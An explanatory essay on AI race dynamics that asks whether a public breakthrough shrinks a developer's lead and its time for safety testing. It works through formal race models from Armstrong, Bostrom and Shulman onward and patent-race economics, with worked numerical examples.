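# When a breakthrough becomes public: lost leads, race dynamics and the time left for AI safety

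## What the argument claims

In writing on AI safety, "race dynamics" means that developers of a powerful technology take fewer precautions because each wants to build it first. AI companies now describe their own position this way. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They said that no company can risk slowing down alone. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can worsen the risks of losing control over AI systems, of their use in cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and of economic disruption.

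One argument is that when a breakthrough becomes public, the developer that made it may lose its lead over rivals, and with it the time it had planned to spend on safety. Some writers conclude that developers should keep such advances secret, while others think secrecy would do more harm.

### A lead and what it pays for

Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that can carry out a month-long research project without supervision. Its managers believe the nearest rival is nine months behind, so they plan six months of tests before release. Two months into the tests, the rival announces a model with the same ability and says customers will have it in a month. The managers can finish the tests and reach the market three months after the rival, or they can release at once, with a third of the testing done, and be first.

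The model is as safe or as dangerous as it was before the breakthrough became public. The remaining four months of tests would find the same faults, but taking the time to run them is now more likely to put the developer behind its competitors.

A *lead* is how far one developer is ahead of its nearest rival. It can be measured in capability or in months, and the same capability gap can last for different lengths of time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, treat a company's capability as the running total of its past development speed, with a top speed of one. If the leader stops and the follower develops at top speed, the follower closes a gap of six units in six units of time. If followers can move twice as fast, say because they have copied a better training method, they close it in half the time. The lead in months matters for testing. The AI safety researcher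 Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, accordingly sorts plans for dealing with misaligned AI (systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) by the lead time available. In one plan the US government secures a lead of one to three years, while another relies on the two to nine months that a single company might have.

A developer acts on the lead it thinks it has. The managers in the example thought they had nine months, and they had two.

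If the laboratory were ahead only in this kind of research task, while rivals had better models overall, it would hold a *niche advantage*, meaning a lead in one method, product or domain. A niche advantage is probably easier to lose than a broad lead, because a single paper can contain everything rivals need to copy it. A broad lead also depends on computing power and data, which stay unequal even when everyone has the same algorithms, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) notes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*.

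The *first-mover advantage* is the extra gain from arriving first rather than later. Suppose such a model is worth 130 to the laboratory that releases it first and 100 to any other laboratory that has one. The first-mover advantage is then 30. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models countries rather than companies, puts this quantity on a scale from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything. At 0, the rival's announcement would give the managers no new reason to change their plan.

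*Safety time* is the calendar time and effort a developer spends on testing and safeguards before it builds, uses or releases a system. The definition includes use because a company can use a model in its own research long before releasing it to customers.

### What makes it a race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) consider contests in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage and a team can get ahead by skimping on precautions. Companies often compete without racing in this sense, because both features have to be present. Drug companies face intense competition and strong pressure to reach the market early, yet Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, observe that they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Regulators demand extensive tests before approval, and a harmful drug brings lawsuits and a ruined reputation, so a company has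 few ways to gain an advantage by testing less.

An arms build-up also differs in the danger it creates. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) distinguish races for a new technology from competitions to build more of an existing weapon. A state that adds missiles makes its rival less secure, and the main danger is war. In a race for a new technology, developing and using it can itself cause a disaster that harms the winner along with everyone else. Patent races, which economists have modelled since the 1970s, also lack this shared danger, and Fudenberg and Koh identify it as the difference between their model and that earlier work.

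The categories overlap when states compete over AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss a contest between the United States and China to build AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. As in earlier arms races, each country would risk being overtaken by its rival or going to war with it. Each would also risk losing control of the AI it had built.

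### What can become public

A *public breakthrough* is an advance that rivals learn of, whether through a paper, a product, a leak or a credible rumour. They may learn, or get hold of, quite different things:

1. That a result is possible. This bare knowledge is a *proof of possibility*, and a rumour can be enough to supply it.
2. How good the result is. Test scores and demonstrations show this, and so does a product that rivals can buy and try.
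3. How the developer did it. Papers and source code carry this knowledge, and so do employees who change jobs.
4. The model itself. Its developer may release it with *open weights*, so that anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or a thief may take them.

Developers can disclose some of these without the others. In April 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Rivals learned that such a system was possible and roughly how good it was, but they did not get the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weights model can measure what it does, but may still not know how its developer trained it.

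Publicity then affects a race in two ways. Developers find out where they stand (*information*), and a capability spreads from the developer that first had it, making rivals more capable (*diffusion*).

In the invented case, the rival had built its model independently, and its announcement only corrected a mistaken belief about the lead. In a different version, the lead really is nine months, but the laboratory publishes its training method on the first day and the rival copies it within two months. The rival's announcement would read the same and the managers would face the same choice, but the laboratory's own paper would have ended the lead.

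A developer that announces a result while concealing the method blocks much of the diffusion but not the information. Some diffusion still occurs, because rivals who know that something can be done stop doubting it and move staff onto it. News of a result travels in a day, while copying takes weeks or months of work. A developer can also delay the news. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish the capabilities a company has deployed from those it has internally, which rivals may see only after a lag.

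Information about a rival can reduce the pressure to race as well as increase it. If the managers had learned that the rival was eighteen months behind, they could have doubled their tests.

### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument for secrecy starts from four premises:

1. When an advance becomes public, its developer's lead shrinks.
2. The smaller the lead, the more a developer gains from speed.
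3. Developers buy speed with safety time.
4. Less safety time makes a catastrophe more likely.

The conclusion is that developers should hold capability advances back.

*Holding back* means not publishing a result, its method or the model itself, or giving access only to selected users.

Publishing a breakthrough can widen a lead instead of shrinking it. Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B overall, but B has a niche advantage, a training method that would move A forward by two months. If B publishes the method and A adopts it, A's lead grows to eight months. The argument is therefore most plausible when a developer that is ahead overall publishes what keeps it ahead.

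A developer gains most from speed when its lead is slightly shorter than the time its tests would take, so a smaller lead does not always make speed more valuable. The laboratory in the earlier example has six months of tests to run. If the rival's release is nine months away, dropping a month of tests makes no difference to who comes first. If it is five months away, the laboratory can come first by dropping a little more than a month. If it is one month away, the laboratory would have to drop more than five months of tests to come first, and its managers may decide that this is not worth it.

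Rivalry is also only one reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the obstacle to slowing down into three parts: developers prefer profits now to profits later, other people bear part of the harm from a disaster, and developers are competing to win. A longer lead directly affects the competition but does little about developers' impatience for profits.

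Developers clearly believe they are in a race. Axios calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would do better if they held off together, but any one that holds off alone does worse. Statements like the petition are decent evidence that people inside the companies feel this pressure, but much weaker evidence of what the companies did under it.

The argument holds only if developers cut safety work to move faster, when they could instead hire more people, rent more computing power or drop a feature. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes a trade-off between safety and speed by treating safety as a tax on capability, since checks and staged deployment slow progress while they reduce risk. Grey and Segerie make the empirical claim that rivals' announcements put developers under pressure to respond quickly, which often cuts planned safety evaluations short. They describe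 a general tendency, so the claim needs checking against what particular companies did. The tendency should also depend on the rules in force, because a developer in a hurry has to save time elsewhere if a regulator fixes the tests in advance.

How much danger a lost month of safety time adds depends on what people would have done with it. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the failures they feared. He now believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. On this view, the value of a delay also depends on when it happens.

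The effect on safety also depends on which developer loses safety time. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the chance of disaster depends on how far the most capable company has moved beyond what safety research and institutions can handle. Under that assumption, a pause by the second-place company does not improve safety while the leader keeps going. If instead each developer's own system can cause a disaster, every developer's tests matter, including those of developers who are behind.

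### Why the conclusion needs a comparison

Even if all four premises are true, the recommendation to hold back does not follow, because the premises describe one downside of publishing and leave out the alternatives.

The laboratory in the example lost its lead even though it had published nothing. Secrecy protects a lead only against rivals who would not have found the result themselves. Even then, the lead helps safety only if the developer spends the extra time on it. Greenblatt describes a plan in which the leading company uses its lead to work on misalignment, but a company could also use the time to get further ahead. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company at the front is better able to pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also accelerates the field.

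Publishing has benefits as well as drawbacks. If it takes two months of testing away from the developer but lets outside researchers find a fault that the developer would have missed, the net effect could be good or bad. Bostrom, who worries about tighter races, still writes that the desirability of openness depends on "complex tradeoffs". Besides publishing a full paper or staying silent, a developer could publish the result without the method, or wait a year. Developers could also agree on *pacing*, which means slowing capability work so that safety work can keep up, as opposed to *racing* at full speed. Anyone who recommends holding back has to show that it leaves a lower chance of catastrophe than these alternatives, and that the reduction in risk justifies what is lost.

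### What the evidence can test

Formal models can show whether the conclusion follows from stated assumptions and which assumption it depends on, but not whether those assumptions are true of any actual company. Experiments give more direct evidence about behaviour. Researchers can put people in a simplified race, change how close the rival is, and observe whether players take more risk, although the simulated disaster causes no real harm.

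Scientists who race to publish the same discovery have their careers at stake, so their work can help show whether haste lowers quality. A hasty paper rarely endangers the public, though. Historical cases such as the race for the atomic bomb involved both danger and secrecy, but there are few of them, and nobody can rerun one with a longer lead.

The record of AI developers is the most direct evidence of how quickly rivals catch up and what happens to safety work when they do. But it is hard to interpret, because companies choose what to disclose about their tests and may cut a test short for reasons unrelated to a rival. Nobody has data on an AI catastrophe, so the claim that less time for safety work makes one more likely has to rely on smaller failures and on reasoning.

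## One-shot models of a race

Armstrong and colleagues put this argument into a formal model in 2013 (published in a journal in 2016). It is a one-shot game in which all teams decide once, at the same time, how careful to be, and then the race is over. The later models in this section each change one or two of its assumptions.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and no other team gets to build one. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

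A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is *enmity*, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's success as just as bad as a disaster.

Total safety always lowers a team's score by one point, so µ measures how much teams can differ in capability relative to that reduction. If µ is 10, the typical gap between two teams is about three points, and cutting safety rarely changes who wins. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat a careful rival of any strength by taking no precautions.

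The solution is an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every team knows every team's capability. The leader is the strongest team, the follower is the second strongest, and Δ is the difference between their capabilities.

If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only with a safety level below s − Δ, because it must make up for its lower capability by being less careful. Winning is then worth just under s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore gains by overtaking only if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, or equivalently if s > Δ/e.

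Under public information, the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Going above Δ/e would give the follower a reason to undercut the leader, who would then lose the race. Choosing less safety would add risk for no benefit, since the leader wins anyway.

When e = 1, the follower gains nothing from a rival's success, so it will drop every precaution if that gives it a chance of winning. The leader therefore sets its safety level equal to its lead. The risk of disaster is 40% with a lead of 0.6 and 90% with a lead of 0.1. If a full set of precautions takes ten months, and each month lowers the risk by ten percentage points, the first leader does six months of safety work and the second does one.

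But no lead shrinks during this game. The 40% and 90% figures come from two separate races, and in the second the follower was stronger from the start. Treating the difference as the effect of a breakthrough becoming public assumes that the leader can choose its level of safety afresh after the news, but a laboratory that has already finished half its tests cannot undo them. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) points out that teams in a static race cannot observe each other's moves or coordinate over time, which requires a model with repeated moves.

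The example also uses the highest enmity in the model. At e = 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is enough for total safety but a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, so shrinking the lead from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the risk from zero to 80%. At e = 0.1, both leads are enough for total safety, so the leader can lose five sixths of its advantage without any increase in risk.

Enmity depends as much on how bad a disaster would be as on hostility between teams. Suppose winning safely is worth 1 to a team, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −D. On the model's scale, which runs from 0 for a disaster to 1 for winning, losing is then worth D/(1 + D), and enmity is 1/(1 + D). If D is 9, so that going from defeat to disaster is nine times as bad as going from victory to defeat, enmity is 0.1. A developer that seriously believes AI could kill everyone, and cares about it, should therefore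 probably have an enmity well below 1. In this model, such a developer would be dangerous only if the lead were very narrow.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the harm from a catastrophe separately from the benefits of winning, so the harm can outweigh everything a country hopes to gain. Its two countries choose between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider catastrophe bad enough, it is an equilibrium for both to pause. Near-parity is still the most dangerous position, because each country then has the most to gain from racing. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. These choices depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, and they could be wrong.

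A contract can also lower enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formulas to study a promise by developers to donate part of any extremely large profits. Suppose enmity is 1, the winner donates half its profits, and every developer regards the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. The promise then has the same effect on safety as lowering enmity to 0.625. A leader with a lead of 0.6 raises its safety from 0.6 to 0.96, but one with a lead of 0.1 raises it only from 0.1 to 0.16.

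### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare the public case with two others. In one, the no-information case, a team does not even know its own capability. They thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since the researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead to it.

Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth e × s more to the team than a rival's win, so it gains ε × e × s/µ. It also loses ε/n from the added risk in races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss at s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

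In the private case, each team knows only its own capability, x. The same comparison of gains and losses gives s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. Safety rises with capability because a strong team expects to win and so has more to lose from a disaster, while a weak team can hardly win without taking risks.

Averaging over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives an overall risk of disaster for each case. These are the results for e = 1 and µ = 2:

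| Number of teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 1/3 | about 0.42 |
| Five | 0.60 | about 0.67 | about 0.67 |

With two teams and public information, a quarter of races have a lead of at least 1, and the leader is then totally safe. In the other three quarters, the risk averages 56%.

Private information is safer here because it makes the race dangerous only when the winner is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Under public information, even two strong teams are dangerous if they are close in capability. The difference in risk grows as capability matters more. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 10% under public information and just over 1% under private information.

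Armstrong and colleagues called this an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. But the public race is not always more dangerous than the private one. At e = 0.5 and µ = 0.4, the risk of disaster is 73% in the public race and 82% in the private one.

The model can also separate the two effects of publicity, information and diffusion. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.0, again with e = 1 and µ = 2. If neither knows the other's position, the leader chooses safety of 0.8 and wins, with a 20% risk of disaster. If both positions become known, the leader sees that it is only 0.6 ahead, and the risk rises to 40%. If the leader's method also leaks and the follower's capability rises to 1.5, the risk rises to 90%.

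If the method leaks but neither team learns where the other stands or changes its expectations, the leader still chooses a safety level of 0.8. The follower chooses 0.75, the leader wins by a score of 0.8 to 0.75, and the risk stays at 20%. A follower that catches up unnoticed adds no risk in this model, because the leader cuts its safety only when it knows the follower is close. If the follower's capability is 0.4, making both positions public reduces the risk from 20% to zero, because a leader that knows it is 1.2 ahead can choose total safety and still win.

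Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams keep what they know secret where capability or enmity is high, but they also listed sharing discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity and warned that secrecy can hinder trust.

### Races that luck can decide

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score is certain to win, even if it leads by only a thousandth of a point. Real research is less predictable, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the comparison between private and public information depends heavily on the assumption that the highest score always wins. The article is the journal version of the 2022 draft by Emery and colleagues.

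They keep the rest of the 2013 set-up, with two states as the teams, but turn the score into a chance of winning. A state whose score is higher by k wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × k)). This is a logistic *contest function*, and m is *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead in score raises the chance of winning. At m = 0 each state wins half the time, whatever the scores. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55% of the time at m = 2 and 73% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one, in which the higher score always wins.

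Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. The draft applies this to AI. If scaling up known algorithms is enough to produce transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society irreversibly, small differences between leading teams could decide the race. Those differences would matter less if transformative AI depended on an idea no one has found yet.

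More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to change the result. Decisiveness also affects whether public information is safer than private information. When rivals learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety to win if they are close. As decisiveness falls, close rivals gain less from cutting safety and quickly become more careful. States with private information respond more slowly. A weak state that does not know how weak it is still takes risks, and luck now lets it win more often.

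For µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the safer case when m is below about 6. At m = 6, a state whose score is half a point higher still wins 95% of the time, so this result does not require luck to dominate. But at the same µ and e, the 2013 formulas put the risk at about 49.5% in both cases, so a small change is enough to reverse their order. With a larger µ, public information is clearly more dangerous under those formulas, and reversing the order probably requires a less decisive race.

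The same change affects the example of the shrinking lead. Solving the equilibrium conditions in the draft by Emery and colleagues for two rivals with public information and e = 1 gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Leader's safety, lead of 0.6 | Leader's safety, lead of 0.1 | Disaster risk, lead of 0.6 | Disaster risk, lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (2013 model) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 40% | 90% |
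| 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 51% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 42% | 59% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 2% |

At m = 10 the smaller lead still adds 28 points of risk, instead of 50, and at m = 5 it adds 17. At m = 2, however, the race with the smaller lead is safer. Two rivals that are exactly level choose safety of 2/(m × e), which is total safety at m = 2. A follower that is 0.6 behind chooses only about 0.75, and it wins a third of the races by luck. All the danger in the bottom row comes from the follower.

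So the premise that a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous holds over a wide range of decisiveness, but not in a race that luck largely decides. None of these papers measures decisiveness for AI. Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a similar quantity, which Gan sets so that the model reproduces an assumed pace of research. In Gan's example, three laboratories each decide once what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, and the race carries an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. That chance falls to 49% if a head start counts for half as much and rises to 81% if it counts for twice as much. These scenarios are little guide to the actual risk, but the direction of the effect is the same as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

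### Danger from the losers

The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, which matters for a lost lead. But a company that comes second in AI keeps running its own system, which may be nearly as powerful as the winner's.

Emery-Xu and colleagues treat overall safety as a weighted average of both sides' precautions. The winner's precautions have weight γ, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's have weight 1 − γ. At γ = 1 only the winner's precautions count, as in the 2013 model, and at γ = 0.5 both sides' count equally. The draft suggests that γ would be close to 1 if a single discovery suddenly produced transformative AI, and lower if progress were gradual, since laggards would then have capable systems too.

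In their results, risk rises as γ falls, regardless of what the states know. One reason is that the losers tend to be the weaker side, which took fewer precautions. Another is that each side now controls only part of the safety it depends on, and its careful work partly benefits its rival, so both sides do less of it.

The effect can be large. With no information, e = 1, µ = 2 and no luck in the race, two teams choose total safety if only the winner's precautions count. If both teams' precautions count equally, each team's own precautions still set it back as much but give it half the protection. Each team then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

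If losers can cause disasters, a breakthrough that spreads can add risk even if the leader does not react, because the follower now has a more dangerous system. The 2013 model omits this effect.

### Speed and safety from one budget

In the models described so far, each team starts with a fixed level of capability and gives up some of it for safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each company instead divides scarce resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or beyond human level. Spending more on safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom, but delays AGI.

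In this model, dividing the same total resources among more companies raises total speed. It also raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives, because each company puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The no-information case of the 2013 model has a similar logic. A team bears the consequences of its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more teams it is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

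They also find a critical market size below which a company that reaches AGI can expect to be better off than if nobody had. In larger markets, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, but companies race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so as long as others are racing, it may as well try to win.

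Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, that every company loses 100 if it ends in disaster, and that the chance of disaster is 60%. The winner's expected payoff is 40 − 60, or −20. A company that stays out while a rival builds AGI gets −60. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. Every company would prefer that nobody build AGI, but if a rival is going to build it anyway, each would rather be the one that does. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

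In this model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Below the critical size, extra resources reduce the risk of doom because companies spend some of them on safety. Above it, they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between a few companies more dangerous, even though it would delay AGI.

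These results concern the number of companies in a race much more than the gap between first and second. They are still relevant after a public breakthrough, because new companies may enter once they know it is possible. If those companies draw staff and chips away from the existing ones, the race becomes more dangerous even if the leader keeps the same lead over its nearest rival.

The effect of new entrants depends on whether they divide existing resources or bring their own. In Gan's model, every laboratory keeps its own computing power when another enters. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four or five, assuming that extra laboratories do not in themselves add danger at a given pace. If each new laboratory does add danger, competition can push each one to do less capability research as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in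 the cases Gan calculates, for one to five laboratories. In the 2013 model, however, extra teams can lower the risk under private information when capability matters much more than precautions, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that can take precautions and still win.

The two 2026 models give different results for a company that slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if the company can credibly commit to more safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize for winning is large relative to what each laboratory keeps if it loses, and by speeding up if the prize is relatively small. In the main example, which lies on the boundary between these cases, they do neither.

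### The price of safety

In all of these models, more safety means less speed, and the results depend on the exact trade-off. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by the same amount. In practice, the first tests of a new system probably find more for each unit of score lost than later tests do. If so, even a leader with a small lead could run the most valuable tests, and cutting its lead from 0.6 to 0.1 would raise the risk by less than 50 points. The draft by Emery and colleagues cites related work in which developers choose more safety when the trade-off has a more favourable shape. It also notes that developers in these models know exactly what their precautions achieve. Real developers don't know this, and the uncertainty may lead a cautious investor to put less money into safety work.

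In Gan's model, a race can be dangerous even if no laboratory cuts its safety effort. Every laboratory devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research, and knowledge builds up month by month. Racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. If they had to follow a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%. Requiring every laboratory to devote 25% to safety lowers the risk in the race only to about 54%, because the laboratories respond by putting more computing power into capability research. A developer in this position could truthfully say that it had not reduced its safety effort, yet have much less time for safety research.

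The models also differ on whether one developer's progress helps the others. In the 2013 model, capabilities are fixed before the race, so no developer can copy another. Gan also considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once and all work from the same frontier. No laboratory can then get ahead by working faster, and each bears the full danger that its research adds, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. By the logic of the 2013 model, having almost no lead would make them reckless, but only if extra speed could create one. The laboratories slow down this much only if publication is complete and immediate. If findings come out late or laboratories keep some research private, part of the reason to race returns. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same findings. A single published breakthrough in an otherwise secretive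 race is much closer to the 2013 model, because it narrows the present lead and leaves every developer able to gain a new one.

Finally, the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues both fix in advance what the teams know, whereas real developers choose what to reveal. A leader that is far ahead gains by proving it, since the follower may then give up, but one that is barely ahead would rather keep quiet. Rivals who understand this would probably take silence as a sign that the lead is small, so a developer may not get the benefits of the private case by saying nothing.

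## Models of races that unfold over time

The one-shot models leave out what happens when a developer loses its lead. In a race that unfolds over time, a developer can speed up when a rival catches up, slow down when it is alone, or drop out. In the 1980s, economists studying patent races worked out how companies make these choices.

### How a lead can quiet a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two companies that want the same patent. Each company pays a fixed amount per month for research, and its monthly chance of success rises with the time it has already spent. The patent would repay the research costs of one company but not of two. If one company starts even slightly earlier, the other drops out immediately.

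The result comes from reasoning backwards. If both companies stayed in, each would expect a loss until it had enough experience, and a profit after that. The early starter reaches that point first and from then on will not leave. The latecomer, still expecting a loss, would then have to quit. It can foresee this, so it never invests. Its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good as the leader's, but it has no way to overtake the leader.

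A laggard stays in the race if it can jump ahead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. If the research has two stages, a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, the company that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage before its rival, which may then quit. A laggard can also leapfrog if the leader sees the laggard's efforts only after a delay, because the laggard can catch up before the leader responds. As that delay shrinks to zero, a tiny head start is again enough to drive the laggard out. Harris and Vickers continued this line of work in 1987 with *Racing with Uncertainty*. Fudenberg and Koh list it among the studies of how laggards become discouraged when companies can see and respond to each other's progress.

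The effect of publicity on a patent race depends on what becomes public. A firm that learns only how far behind it is may give up, but one that learns the leader's method gets the step it was missing and has a reason to rejoin the race.

Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also model a two-stage race, but each company chooses how hard to work. They prove that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder still if the follower catches up, because the leader then has more to lose and the follower has more to win.

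An example calculated from their equations shows the size of the effect. Suppose the patent is worth 20 and the interest rate is 10% a year. Staying in the race costs 1 a year, and working at a success rate of q per year costs a further 10q² a year. Once one company completes the first stage, the other quits. The leader then works at a success rate of 0.46 a year, so it expects to finish in about 2.2 years. If its first-stage result instead becomes public, so that the rival can start the second stage at once, both companies work at a rate of 0.74 a year. The expected wait for a winner falls to eight months, and the leader's spending doubles from 3.1 to 6.4 a year.

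This is good support for the premise that a lost lead makes developers hurry. It doesn't directly address safety, because a patent race has no risk of disaster and the companies speed up by spending more, not by skipping tests. If safety work needs calendar time, a contest that lasts eight months instead of two years leaves less time for it. If extra staff can also speed up the tests, less safety work is lost.

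### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds a risk of disaster that both sides share, and lets each side wait until it understands the technology better. Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, a state can use the technology or wait. If the round ends without a winner or a disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 2 can use the most powerful version it can build or a weaker one it understands better. The weaker version is less likely to win the race but also less likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it with no risk of causing a disaster.

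Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1 to both sides, where e is enmity as in the one-shot models. Suppose the laggard is at level 1 and the leader at level 2. The laggard can only build something it barely understands. Suppose using it wins the race 60% of the time, causes a disaster 20% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If the leader is otherwise sure to win safely, the chance of winning raises the laggard's expected payoff by 0.6 × e and the risk of disaster lowers it by 0.2 × (1 − e), so the gamble is worth taking when e is above 0.25. If the laggard's version is so weak that it wins only 10% of the time, with the same risk of disaster, e has to be above about 0.67.

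The leader can anticipate the laggard's gamble. In one example, enmity is 0.3, both sides learn very slowly, and the leader's most powerful version also carries a 20% risk of disaster but otherwise almost always works. The leader then does better by using that version immediately than by waiting for the laggard to gamble, and the race ends in disaster about 20% of the time. If the laggard catches up instead, both states can use the weaker version with a proper understanding of it. With a 2% risk per attempt, the chance that the race ends in disaster falls to 2.5%.

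In this example, losing the lead makes the race much safer, the opposite of the result in the 2013 model. Stafford and colleagues prove that a tie is safer than a gap when enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a decent chance of working. When either is lower, the laggard waits while it is behind and starts taking risks once it catches up, so a tie is more dangerous. When both are low enough, neither state uses the technology until it is safe. The proof needs some further conditions, such as the better-understood version carrying little risk. It also compares the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, and in the example above there is another equilibrium in which two tied states both use their most powerful versions.

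The most dangerous rival in this model is therefore one that is behind but could still win. A leak that gives a rival with no chance of winning a realistic one can raise the risk a great deal, while a further leak that brings it level can lower the risk again. Stafford and colleagues describe both effects when states can no longer keep secrets from each other. They add that a state with a temporary advantage would have reason to use it before it disappears.

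The claim that caution makes a tie safe depends heavily on the assumption that a state which catches up in power also catches up in understanding. A state that learns the technology through its own research probably does, but a thief who copies a finished cyberweapon gets the power immediately and may understand very little about it. In that case, there is no reason to expect the same caution.

The same model suggests that publishing safety results can raise the overall risk, because states that would have left a powerful version alone may start to use it once it becomes somewhat safer. In one calculation, with an enmity of 0.3, the overall risk jumps when the risk of using the most powerful version falls below about 20%, and again below about 17%. Below 17%, the states already use their most powerful versions at every stage, so any further safety improvement reduces the overall risk.

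### Pacing behind a safety threshold

In Stafford and colleagues' model, states decide when to use a technology. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that choose how fast to develop a technology and can change speed at any moment. Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, below the companies' top speed of 1.

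A disaster can happen only when the more capable company is above the threshold. It can then strike at any moment, at a rate (the *hazard*) that either stays the same or rises with the company's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each unit of capability raises a company's own profit by a proportion α and lowers its rival's by a smaller proportion β.

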